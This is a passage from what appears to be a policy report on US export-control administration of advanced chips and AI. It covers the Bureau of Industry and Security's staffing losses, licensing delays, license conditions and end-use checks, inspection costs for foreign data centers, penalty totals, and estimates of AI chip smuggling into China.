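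Accounts differ on why people left. Some took buyouts or resigned, and the bureau pushed out some of its experts, according to sources cited by Marine Link. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the administration also laid off some of the bureau's employees during the October 2025 government shutdown, though a judge temporarily blocked the layoffs. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled workers who didn't want to change how they did their jobs. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, blamed the leadership's "baseless distrust" of career staff, which may well be another description of the same conflict.

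The bureau seems to have lost about the same share of its staff as the Commerce Department as a whole, even though the administration was calling the bureau's work vital to national security and asking Congress to expand it. The department lost roughly 20 percent of its staff, according to a GAO report that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cites in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

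The bureau has also limited its staff's contact with industry and reduced its coordination with allies, according to Timura and Toussaint (2026), two lawyers who advise exporters, in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*. In November 2026, *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) still described a department that was stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. This reduced contact weakens the argument that closeness to industry makes Commerce a good department to run export controls.

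### Why licensing slowed down

In fiscal 2025 the bureau processed 30,500 license applications, 20 percent below the average for 2019 through 2023, according to Warren's Senate Banking Committee letter, which takes the number from the bureau's annual report. Two people familiar with the data had told Bloomberg that the drop in 2025 was about 25 percent. The figures may differ only because Bloomberg's sources were comparing 2025 with 2024, or counting calendar years.

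Applications also took much longer, averaging 62 days in 2025, against 38 in fiscal 2023. The Semiconductor Industry Association's figure of 76 days, double the earlier average, is also cited, but it covers only its members' applications for licenses to send chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom in the first half of 2025. The 38-day average covers every kind of product and destination, so the comparison doesn't show that waiting times doubled. Chip licenses may always have been slower than average. A person familiar with the bureau's operations also pointed out that chips for allies need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist, and those cases deserve a careful look.

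Licensing stalled even for sales that the administration wanted. Nvidia said on July 14, 2025 that the government had promised licenses for its H20 chip, and Lutnick confirmed that the sales could go ahead. Sources later told reporters that no licenses had been issued. One US official called the licensing backlog the longest in more than three decades, according to Maritime Professional.

Departures can explain only part of the drop in applications processed. Export Administration lost nearly a fifth of its people and the bureau processed a fifth fewer applications, which suggests that output per employee hardly changed. But fiscal 2025 ended in September, and the count of departures runs to the following April. The unit therefore had more people during the year than the comparison assumes, and they must have processed fewer applications on average than before.

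Orders from senior officials would explain that. Soon after the administration took office, officials told licensing officers to stop processing applications, and the pause lasted for months, according to Transport Topics. A photograph of a licensing officer's written procedures showed that the pause was in effect in March 2025. Kessler then insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, several people said, and Lutnick often demanded the final say. Earlier under secretaries had rarely looked at individual applications. In November 2026, former officials told CBS News about "micromanaging" under Lutnick (*Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, 2026).

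This would cause delays because the bureau handles 30,500 applications a year, or about 120 every working day. An under secretary who spent eight hours a day reviewing them would have four minutes for each. Kessler has a computer system to speed up the checks and presumably skips most of the routine cases. But an application that does need his attention has to wait for him, and he also runs tariff investigations and testifies to Congress.

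Officials and their defenders give a different account. The Commerce Department declined to comment to Bloomberg, but the person familiar with the bureau's operations blamed a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications. That person agreed that the administration had taken more control over the bureau's work, but denied that this had caused a backlog and called the accounts of Lutnick's involvement false. Kessler reportedly told a staff meeting in February 2026 that there was no pause and that the statistics showed no change in licensing, and some of the audience groaned. The person familiar with the bureau's operations also called that account of the meeting false.

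The shutdown and the missing applications could explain more than critics acknowledge. If applications fell by 15 percent and the bureau processed nothing for 43 days, about 12 percent of a year, the total for calendar 2025 would fall by 25 percent, the figure Bloomberg's sources gave.

The explanation fails for the other numbers. The shutdown began in October 2025, after fiscal 2025 had ended, so it cannot have reduced that year's total of 30,500. It cannot have lengthened the waits in the first half of 2025 either. And a fall in applications should shorten the queue. (Some exporters may also have held back applications because they had heard that licensing was frozen, in which case the fall was partly a result of the delays.)

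The White House also defends slower licensing as better licensing. A spokesman told Bloomberg that the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping" decisions were over, and Kessler told Congress much the same. The bureau approved 85 percent of applications in fiscal 2023, so some reviews may have been too lax. But if the extra weeks went into closer scrutiny, the bureau should be able to show more denials or tougher conditions. Neither the spokesman nor Kessler offered figures for either.

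The pause and the reviews at the top seem to explain the long waits better than the departures do, because waits were already long in the first half of 2025, when many of the experienced people were still there or had only just left. A new secretary could end the personal reviews in a week. Without such a change, Congress could pay for hundreds of new positions and still not speed anything up. By now the departures are probably adding to the delays too, and the lost experience will take years to rebuild.

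A safety condition would add work at the points where applications already wait. Someone would have to read the test results for each model, and the first few decisions would almost certainly go to the department's top officials. The resulting delay would burden even honest companies in cities such as Tokyo or London.

### The slow repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

The repeal of the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule gives some idea of how well the bureau can still write rules. Commerce formally repealed the rule in November 2026, eighteen months after the government announced that it would not enforce it, as the investment writer Michael Gayed (2026) noted in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. Until then the rule stayed in the regulations, and exporters had to rely on the government's word.

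A repeal is usually easy to draft, and ECRA let the Bureau of Industry and Security skip the usual comment period. Deciding what should replace the repealed rule was harder. Commerce drafted at least one replacement and withdrew it. When the November 2026 rule finally appeared, the bureau credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it.

That credit line could mean that the bureau no longer had the people to write a complicated chip rule, which would fit the loss of Borman and the semiconductor director. It could also mean that other parts of the government no longer trusted Commerce to write one. The day before the release, Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026) reported in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* that the department had cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite the concerns of cabinet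 officials and intelligence agencies.

Other rules from the same period suggest that drafting was not the main problem. The bureau changed its rule on Nvidia's H200 the month after the President announced the sales to China. A few months earlier it had issued the Affiliates Rule, a large and difficult change that extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies partly owned by listed firms. China cited the rule as one reason for limiting exports of rare earth magnets, and the administration suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce. According to Bloomberg's sources, career staff had warned Kessler that the rule would be hard to implement, though the bureau's anonymous defender disputes this.

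So the bureau could still produce a rule quickly when the President or Kessler wanted one. The government seems to have known it didn't want the AI Diffusion Rule but taken a year and a half to settle on an alternative. More drafters would not have helped much, though drafters with more experience might have noticed sooner that an unenforced rule can leave a gap in export controls.

Whether it left a gap in the license requirements is disputed. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced an older, narrower set of requirements with a worldwide one. The doubtful case is a chip sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country, such as a data center in Malaysia with a parent company in Beijing. On paper, the worldwide requirement still covered that sale. But the bureau had said it would not enforce the requirement, and if the older text was no longer in the regulations, a seller could argue that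 it didn't need a license.

Warren's Senate Banking Committee letter treats the gap as real. She wrote that the bureau had created loopholes by "rescinding" the rule without replacing it, and cited Politico reports that China may have obtained thousands of advanced chips through an oversight. The bureau's November 15 release implies that there was no gap. It describes the new rule as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around "existing restrictions," as if the restrictions on physical chips had been in force all along. The release does not discuss subsidiaries.

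The wording of the new rule gives Warren some support. Morrison Foerster describes it as restoring the prior license requirements for China and a number of other countries, and the government would not have needed to restore requirements that were plainly still in force. But a flaw in the text does not prove that chips were shipped. The reports Warren quotes say only that chips "may" have reached China, and a cautious exporter would have applied for a license anyway.

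If there was a gap, the bureau could have narrowed it without a new rule by publishing guidance that sales to Chinese-owned subsidiaries still needed a license. Warren cites a June 2026 Politico report headlined "Commerce nixed tighter China guidance for chipmakers". If that guidance would have covered those sales, the gap stayed open for at least the last five months because someone in the department chose to leave it open.

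## How are conditions on a license set and checked?

License conditions often come from the reviewers at Defense, State and Energy. Officials told GAO that conditions take considerable effort to write. Officials tend to add conditions when technology is going to China or to countries that make aerospace parts for China. A Defense reviewer might propose barring the Malaysian cloud company from renting computing power to firms with ties to the Chinese military.

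If the departments disagree about a condition, the chair of the Operating Committee decides, unless somebody appeals. The bureau then writes the license, and the reviewers who negotiated the condition have to trust the bureau to include it. The exporter passes the condition on to the buyer, so the Malaysian company learns of its duty to the American government from a chip seller that wants to keep it as a customer.

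### The conditions that disappeared

Defense officials gave GAO seven examples of licenses from which the bureau had removed at least one condition that the Operating Committee had already agreed to. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore and Ukraine, among other places. The bureau had not consulted Defense, whose reviewers found out only when they looked up old licenses as precedents for new applications.

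The bureau told GAO that it had removed conditions from five of the seven licenses because those conditions did not comply with a memorandum it had sent the other departments in November 2014. In three cases, the conditions repeated assurances from the exporter. In the other two, they concerned items or uses that the exporter had not requested or that were unrelated to the sale. The bureau said it eventually imposed conditions on the remaining two licenses, but it is unclear whether these were the conditions the committee had agreed on.

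The memorandum addressed the confusion that some exporters felt about conditions that merely restated the regulations. The bureau created a standard introduction for every license, so reviewers no longer needed to add a condition if the ordinary rules were enough. Defense officials called the memorandum outdated and confusing, and said it was unclear whether the other departments had ever agreed to it. They said the leaders of Defense and the bureau both accepted that it did not let the bureau remove conditions without consultation. Officials at State and Energy also told GAO that people had misinterpreted the bureau's guidance.

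Defense found these seven licenses by chance, so there may be others, though seven is very few for an agency that processes tens of thousands of applications a year. Nobody needs a condition about goods that aren't being shipped, but the three licenses with repeated assurances are harder to dismiss, because an assurance comes from the seller and a condition can bind the buyer. If a chip seller assured the bureau that its customer would test its AI models before release, an official could delete a testing condition as a duplicate, and the customer might never receive the requirement in writing.

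In 2023 the bureau agreed to stop removing such conditions and to send disagreements to dispute resolution instead. GAO doubted this would be enough, because the seven cases had already been through dispute resolution when the conditions were removed. It recommended that the bureau consult the other departments before changing their conditions, and that they all agree on new written guidance. Commerce accepted both recommendations in June 2025.

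It also accepted a recommendation to give reviewers access to all relevant information on each application. The bureau processes applications in its own unclassified system, while the other departments use Defense's classified one. Defense officials said their system was meant to be the official database for everyone, but the bureau uses it only to send cases out and collect recommendations. Bureau officials acknowledged that no single system held everything reviewers needed, and suggested a shared portal for classified files. Until there is one, a reviewer may have to write a condition for a buyer without reading the bureau's background report on them.

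### What an end-use check involves

A breach may come to light through a tip, an intelligence report or an oddity in shipping records. The bureau's main way of looking for one is the end-use check. It carried out 1,033 of these in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023, by GAO's count. License applications grew slightly faster, so the rate stayed at roughly one check for every 25 applications. (The comparison is loose, since the bureau also checks some goods that were shipped without a license.)

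The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of how these checks work, covering those related to Russia and Belarus. Specialists at the bureau choose the shipments by searching export records, licenses and intelligence. They try to get the exporter's paperwork, including a copy of the license with its conditions, and notify the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer then arranges the visit with the American embassy and the host government. If the bureau has no officer nearby, it can send agents from the United States.

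The host government can prevent a visit by refusing consent. Even if the government cooperates, the buyer may know that inspectors are coming and have time to prepare. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* mentions agreements that require foreign parties to coordinate with the Bureau on export enforcement, which may make it harder for some governments to refuse in future.

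At the site, the officer looks for the goods, asks how the buyer is using them and collects evidence such as photographs and invoices. The officer then recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision:

- **Favorable:** the buyer is complying with the license and the regulations.
- **Unfavorable:** there are signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone to somebody else.
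- **Unverified:** the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer would not cooperate or the officer could not find the business.

After an unfavorable rating, the specialist must open an investigative lead. After either bad rating, the specialist must put the buyer on an internal watch list so its future license applications get closer screening.

A visit is a good way to confirm that a company exists and that the goods are where they should be. It can also expose crude misuse, such as a machine tool in a missile factory. An officer in a data center can count chips and compare serial numbers with the invoice, but a chip running a hospital's software looks the same as one simulating a weapon. A favorable rating mostly describes the day of the visit, since the buyer could move the chips a week later.

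### What the auditors found

The bureau rated 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. It rated 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified, almost 20 percent in total, and cites this as evidence that the checks work. The checks clearly do find suspicious buyers, but in most of these 132 cases the officer could not complete the check.

The follow-up was poor. Officials told the auditors that a buyer should go on the watch list within days, but this happened promptly after only 26 of the 94 unverified checks. One buyer was added after 706 days, and 15 were never added. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks produced no investigative lead. An officer reported that a supposed Hong Kong buyer had no premises there and recommended putting it on the bureau's public Unverified List. Nobody nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

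Many of the records were incomplete too. The auditors examined 157 checks and found that 111 lacked supporting documents in the bureau's case system. Specialists could produce many of the missing files on request, but for seven checks they found nothing at all, including the officer's own report. (The sample contained every bad result and only 25 of the 544 favorable ones, so the proportion may be different for checks as a whole.)

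The results for China were similar. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed all 642 post-shipment checks that the bureau had approved for China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 through 2024 and found 99 still open in the case system. Inspectors had never carried out 23 of them, which covered goods worth $1.75 million. In most of the other 76, an inspector had made the visit but nobody had rated the result and sent it to a supervisor, a step that should take no more than ten days. Half of the 76 had been open for over a year.

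Managers learned of the overdue checks from the auditors. The case system cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, so supervisors have to open the records one by one. The bureau plans to replace the system rather than add reminders to it. Under Secretary Kessler accepted the recommendations but objected to the auditors' conclusion that enforcement was inadequate, because they had examined only one part of it. He also blamed the previous administration, although the audited period began during President Trump's first term.

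These problems date back to at least 2020, when an audit found that specialists chose shipments in different ways and left some checks open for years. The bureau responded with written guides, but they explained only how to enter data. *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, a study by the think tank CSIS from the early months of the 2022 chip controls, described analysts working mainly with Google searches and Excel. The 2026 audit on Russia found specialists still searching millions of shipping records by hand and tracking the results in spreadsheets. One looked at shipments from the past year, while another went back five years.

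An earlier inspector general's report found that the bureau's process for approving licenses adequately reduced the risk of wrongly approving exports to China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. But the report also found that the bureau had not minimized the risk of unauthorized releases of technology and software. That weakness matters for AI controls because a company can release a model without shipping anything.

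### How many checks are enough?

Both audits stress that the bureau checks far less than 1 percent of exports. For China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, it made 174 checks for nearly 1.8 million exports, or about one in 10,000. In response to the Russia audit, the bureau said that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or, like farm goods, carry too little risk to justify a check. The bureau is right that the percentage is misleading. The share of risky shipments it checks would be more useful, but nobody has calculated it.

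The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General asked the bureau to assess how many high-risk shipments it needed to check, and the bureau refused. It argued that priorities change, that officers cannot always get access, and that an arbitrary number would tempt staff to rush. The auditors replied that the bureau already sets annual targets for checks. They had the better argument, because the bureau can estimate how many checks are necessary without making staff hurry through them. Without an estimate, Congress can't tell whether the bureau is asking for too few officers or too many.

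During the period of the Russia audit, the bureau had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, in ten locations. In its 2026 budget request, it proposed to more than double the number of officers. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65, though these counts may not cover quite the same jobs as the earlier ones. More officers would mean more visits, but the overdue China checks were mostly waiting for someone to process the results. GAO also found in February 2025 that staffing gaps, limited training, potentially conflicting duties and insufficient data were hampering the monitoring of firearms exports.

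The administration wants to shrink the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, which found most of these problems. The office's *FY 2027 Congressional Submission* would cut its directly funded positions from 175 to 143, including a cut from 112 to 92 in audits and evaluations. The bureau's enforcement unit would more than double in the same year.

### Trusted foreign data centers

In October 2024 the bureau created an authorization for data centers that comes closer to continuing supervision. It extended the older "validated end user" program, in which the government approves foreign companies in advance so that suppliers can ship to them without a license for each sale. Data center operators can now apply in most countries where advanced chips need a license, but not in those under a US arms embargo, such as China.

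The rule in the Federal Register (2024) requires applicants to describe their customers, security, network and any business with blacklisted parties. The host government must give assurances about the "safe and secure use of the technology". A committee from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then decides. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to grant the status but only a majority to revoke it. This gives the other departments much more power than they have over an ordinary license.

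The Code of Federal Regulations also requires applicants to agree to on-site reviews by American officials. Companies granted the status must report twice a year on their chip inventory, how they use the computing power, who their customers are, and what those customers do with it. The bureau can add conditions for each company, such as security measures, a ban on access for people working for blacklisted parties, and limits on the computing power the company may provide to countries of concern.

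It is unclear how many companies hold the authorization. The bureau expected ten applications under the rule. The section that created the authorization was still in the regulations in July 2026, according to *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the program through the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule's detailed guidelines were still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* in August 2026. They required a count of chips at every facility, round-the-clock guards or intrusion detection, windowless server rooms, and a yearly cybersecurity certificate from an accredited outside assessor. They also restricted where companies could train the most advanced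 models and store their weights. They did not require anyone to test whether a model was dangerous.

The guidelines on training and storing models refer to the control-list entry for model weights. The bureau has since removed that entry, so those guidelines can hardly still apply as written. The basic authorization predates the AI Diffusion Rule and does not depend on it. It is probably the best existing place for a safety condition, because the authorized company deals directly with the government, agrees in advance to inspections and could lose a valuable status.

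The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the Chinese plants of Intel, Samsung and SK hynix from the older validated end-user program. The bureau expected this to produce another 1,000 license applications a year, which gives some idea of how much licensing work the status had spared companies. In the rule, the bureau did not accuse the companies of breaking any condition. A company that can lose its status while following the rules has less reason to spend money on following them.

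### The cost of regular inspections

The right to inspect a data center is useful only if the bureau has people to send. Suppose it had authorized 200 foreign data centers and visited each twice a year. Suppose also that each visit, including preparation and the report, took three people three weeks, or 45 person-days, and that an inspector worked 220 days a year. These figures are illustrative assumptions, not the bureau's.

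The visits would take 200 × 2 × 45 = 18,000 person-days a year. At 220 working days each, that would require about 82 full-time inspectors. The bureau hopes to have 65 officials abroad, and they also have to check machine tools, aircraft parts and everything else it controls. If all 25 of its present officials only inspected these data centers, they could reach each one about once every 20 months.

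The number of inspectors the bureau would need depends heavily on the length of a visit. It would need 41 with one visit a year, 18 with two visits of ten person-days each, and four with two visits of two person-days each.

Current checks seem closer to the short end. The bureau's system recorded 2,988 end-use checks of all kinds over fiscal 2022 and 2023. If the 11 officers had done them all, each would have completed about 136 a year, or one every 1.6 working days. Other staff did some of the checks, so the officers had more time for each one, but far less than 45 person-days. A day or two may be enough to count chips in a small facility, but not to go through a large operator's logs, interview its engineers and compare its customer list with its bills.

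### What inspectors could not verify

More inspectors would help with conditions on where the chips are and who can get into the building. Many safety conditions concern how a company trained, tested or used a model, and a visit to a data center would provide little evidence about that:

| Safety condition | What an inspector could see | What the inspector could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model for dangerous abilities before release | A test report | Whether the testers tried hard, and whether customers are using the same version |
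| Train no model above a certain size | The number of chips and the company's logs | Whether the logs are complete, and whether chips elsewhere did part of the training |
| Keep certain information out of the training data | Perhaps some stored data | What went into a model, especially if the company trained it somewhere else |
| Prevent customers from using a model for dangerous work | A written policy and a customer list | What customers asked the model to do, and whether it helped |
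| Report serious incidents | The reports that the company filed | Incidents that it kept to itself |

The bureau has already written conditions that an inspector could not check by looking at the servers. The January 2025 guidelines let approved companies fine-tune the most advanced models (train them further for a particular purpose) even in countries where they could not train such models from scratch, but limited the fine-tuning to 25 percent of the original training. To check that percentage, the bureau would have needed reliable records of both the fine-tuning and the original training, which another company might have done in another country.

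The bureau could ask for better evidence, such as access to the model, tamper-resistant logs and interviews with the people who ran the tests. It could also make companies hire outside assessors, as the guidelines did for cybersecurity. That would save inspectors' time, but the bureau would still need someone who could judge the assessors' work. Much of the evidence would also be with the model's developer, whose offices and staff may be thousands of miles from the data center that holds the license.

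## Are violators caught and punished?

When the bureau finds a violation, it can warn the company, fine it or bar it from exporting, and the Justice Department can prosecute. Fines have risen steeply since 2024, and in March 2026 prosecutors brought the largest chip-smuggling case so far. But a few cases account for most of the money, and the biggest fine of 2026 was for shipments that ended in 2022. The best estimates suggest that smugglers had moved several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China by the end of 2025.

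### The penalty totals

The totals in BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* are for calendar years:

| Year | Civil penalties | Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | $6 million | $16 million |
| 2025 | $108 million | $216 million | $324 million |

In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that the bureau had already imposed twice as much in civil penalties that year as in 2025. A $252 million fine on the equipment maker Applied Materials alone exceeded that level.

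The 2025 total depends just as heavily on Cadence Design Systems, which makes tools for designing chips. The bureau fined it $95.3 million and a court added a criminal fine of $78.5 million, for a total of $174 million, more than half of the $324 million. Without Cadence, the year's civil penalties would have been about $13 million, not much more than in 2024. The bureau suspended half of its fine until Cadence paid the criminal one. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts Cadence's combined penalties and forfeitures at $140 million, less than the two announced fines alone, so the bureau's total probably includes money that Cadence will never pay.

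John Walker forfeited another $70.2 million in a case the bureau describes as helicopter parts going to the Philippines. The charges included aircraft fraud, employing unqualified mechanics and money laundering, but none were under the export-control laws. Walker and Cadence together account for three-quarters of the 2025 total.

The bureau advertises an 18-fold increase in fines, but it is measured from 2024, which was a low year. In 2023 the bureau fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million, still its largest stand-alone penalty, over sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. According to an October 2026 notice on Newsroom America, CSIS found a smaller but still big increase, with fines triple their recent averages.

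Case counts are a better guide to how much enforcement there is. Indictments rose 45 percent, from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025. In fiscal 2025 the bureau sent 455 warning letters, seized goods 232 times and completed 53 administrative actions. Only 11 of those actions were settlements. Another 29 barred people from exporting after a court had convicted them, and the other 13 were temporary orders, mostly renewals against Russian airlines.

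The bureau counts 65 criminal convictions for the same year. Many were for sending guns to Mexico and the Caribbean or aircraft parts to Russia, and one company had distributed unregistered pesticides. None of the listed convictions was for smuggling AI chips, though courts sealed two others.

### What the companies did

Applied Materials makes ion implanters, machines that chipmakers use to alter the electrical properties of silicon. Its customers included SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. In the spring of 2020 the company began preparing for possible US restrictions on such customers. It planned to partly build the machines in Massachusetts, finish them in South Korea and ship them to China from there.

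On September 25, 2020, the bureau informed Applied Materials by letter that the company now needed a license to send these machines to SMIC. The next day, a manager told employees to "go into hyper drive" on South Korea, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. SMIC was added to the Entity List that December. Between March 2021 and June 2022, Applied Materials shipped SMIC equipment for 54 machines without a license and tried to ship two more.

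The company's compliance staff had reasoned that finishing the machines in Korea made them Korean. That test comes from customs law and does not appear in the EAR. The mistake may have been honest, but it benefited the company, which had plenty of chances to check. It applied for over 100 licenses for shipments to SMIC between 2020 and 2022, and it sped up the Korean work because it feared losing business to foreign competitors while it waited.

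The bureau announced the settlement in February 2026, almost five years after the first completed shipment. BIS (2026) credited its Boston field office and Homeland Security Investigations with the case but did not explain how they had learned of the shipments. The $252 million fine was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows, and about 1 percent of the company's revenue for fiscal 2022. The compliance employees and executives responsible no longer work at the company.

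Cadence sold $45.3 million of chip-design hardware, software and technology to Central South CAD Center, an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. According to the bureau, the blacklisted organizations that Cadence supplied were critical to modernizing China's nuclear weapons. Cadence's lawyers had spotted the connection and worked to drop the customer, but the company then exported to another organization associated with the university. Cadence pleaded guilty in the criminal case and admitted 61 violations in the civil one.

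Bosch's case involved a more obscure rule. Two of its German subsidiaries made sensors and automotive software that reached Huawei or its affiliates. The goods were German, but the plants used equipment derived from American technology, and since 2020 a US rule had required a license for such products. The bureau found that Bosch's small team for US export controls lacked the expertise to handle the new rule. Bosch reported itself and in June 2026 accepted a civil penalty of $36 million. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, the first time its National Security Division had done so under a policy revised that March, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

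The big cases of 2025 and 2026 make the bureau look consistently severe, but its fines have varied enormously in relation to the goods:

| Company and date of settlement | Goods and destination | Value of goods | Civil penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, November 2024 | Silicon wafers to a Chinese company on the Entity List | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% |
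| Integra Technologies, December 2024 | Transistors to Russia | $6.7 million | $3.3 million, of which the bureau suspended $1.5 million | 49% |
| Cadence, July 2025 | Chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | $45.3 million | $95.3 million, half of it suspended | 210% |
| Andritz, July 2025 | Industrial refiner plates to Russia | $3.2 million | $1.6 million | 50% |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Ion implanters to SMIC | $126.3 million | $252 million | 200% |
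| A California manufacturer, April 2026 | Brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List | $0.4 million | $1.7 million, all suspended | 425% |

KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes the brush maker's case, in which sales through distributors went on for three years. The percentage can exceed 200 because the law also allows a flat amount for each violation, which is a larger percentage of small sales.

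The bureau learned of several of the recent cases because the companies reported themselves. Exyte disclosed that it had failed to prevent transfers of goods to blacklisted companies and paid $1.5 million, when the maximum was over $5 million, according to Mondaq (2026). At the thermal-camera maker Teledyne FLIR, an employee noticed that the company's screening system had missed a restricted address in Hong Kong. The company disclosed this and another violation and still paid $1 million, according to JD Supra's *BIS Fines Thermal Camera Exporter $1 Million for China Export Violations*. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that if the government gets tougher on companies that come forward, more of them may deal with violations internally. An agency that raises its fines has to keep the discount for self-reporting large enough that companies still come forward, particularly about violations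 it has little other way of finding, such as a missed safety test.

### The servers in Southeast Asia

The bureau helped lead the investigation behind the largest smuggling case. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion of servers to China. The servers were made by the American company Super Micro Computer and contained Nvidia chips. The accused are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The US Attorney, quoted by the Department of Justice, said they had lied and concealed "all to drive sales".

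According to prosecutors, a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, and brokers then sent most of them on to China. To fool auditors, the group allegedly falsified records and set up dummy servers, using a hair dryer to move the serial-number labels. An inspector who only compared serial numbers with invoices would probably have missed the deception.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. Tom's Hardware reported a trial date of November 2, but the judge has since moved the trial to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer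 Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

Around the start of October 2026, prosecutors also charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. These prosecutions show that the government can catch a large smuggling ring, but it apparently took a long time in the Super Micro case. The bureau had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian company well before the charges became public, and prosecutors say that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone.

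### How many chips get through

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power. It estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips was smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate does not include chips outside China that Chinese customers rent over the internet.

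Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. One estimate starts from the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that left legitimate channels, according to court cases and press investigations. Nearly 90 percent of these come from the Super Micro case and the allegations about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch lowered the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a middle figure of about 530,000.

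The other estimate starts from the black market in China. Drawing on reporters' contacts with dealers, the researchers assumed that 38 to 150 dealers were active in 2024 and that each handled 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They multiplied the two, made similar assumptions for 2025, and added a share for buyers who bypass dealers, which gave a total of about 700,000 chips. The final figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the one based on court cases and investigations.

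The agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, but each has a range that spans roughly a factor of ten, so they were likely to agree anyway. The scaling-up also depends on Epoch AI's guess that journalists and investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips. Nobody has measured that rate. Epoch AI based its guess partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which had found detection rates of 25 and 33 percent.

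In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). Its middle figure was about 140,000. Its researchers found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and the sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's newer estimate for 2024 is similar, at 169,000 chips, but it is only partly independent because Epoch took much of its dealer model from CNAS.

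Chinese trade records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

Counting only documented cases gives a much smaller number. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade through public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS (2026) considers these figures almost certainly too low, because they cover only chips named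 in public documents, and few smugglers would name them there.

Epoch AI's middle estimate would come to about $12 billion at the price per unit of computing power in the Super Micro case. The $324 million in penalties is small by comparison, and hardly any of it was for AI chips. But the estimate stops at the end of 2025, before the Applied Materials fine and the Super Micro charges, so we can't use it to judge whether either has deterred anyone.

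### What the Senate found in 2024

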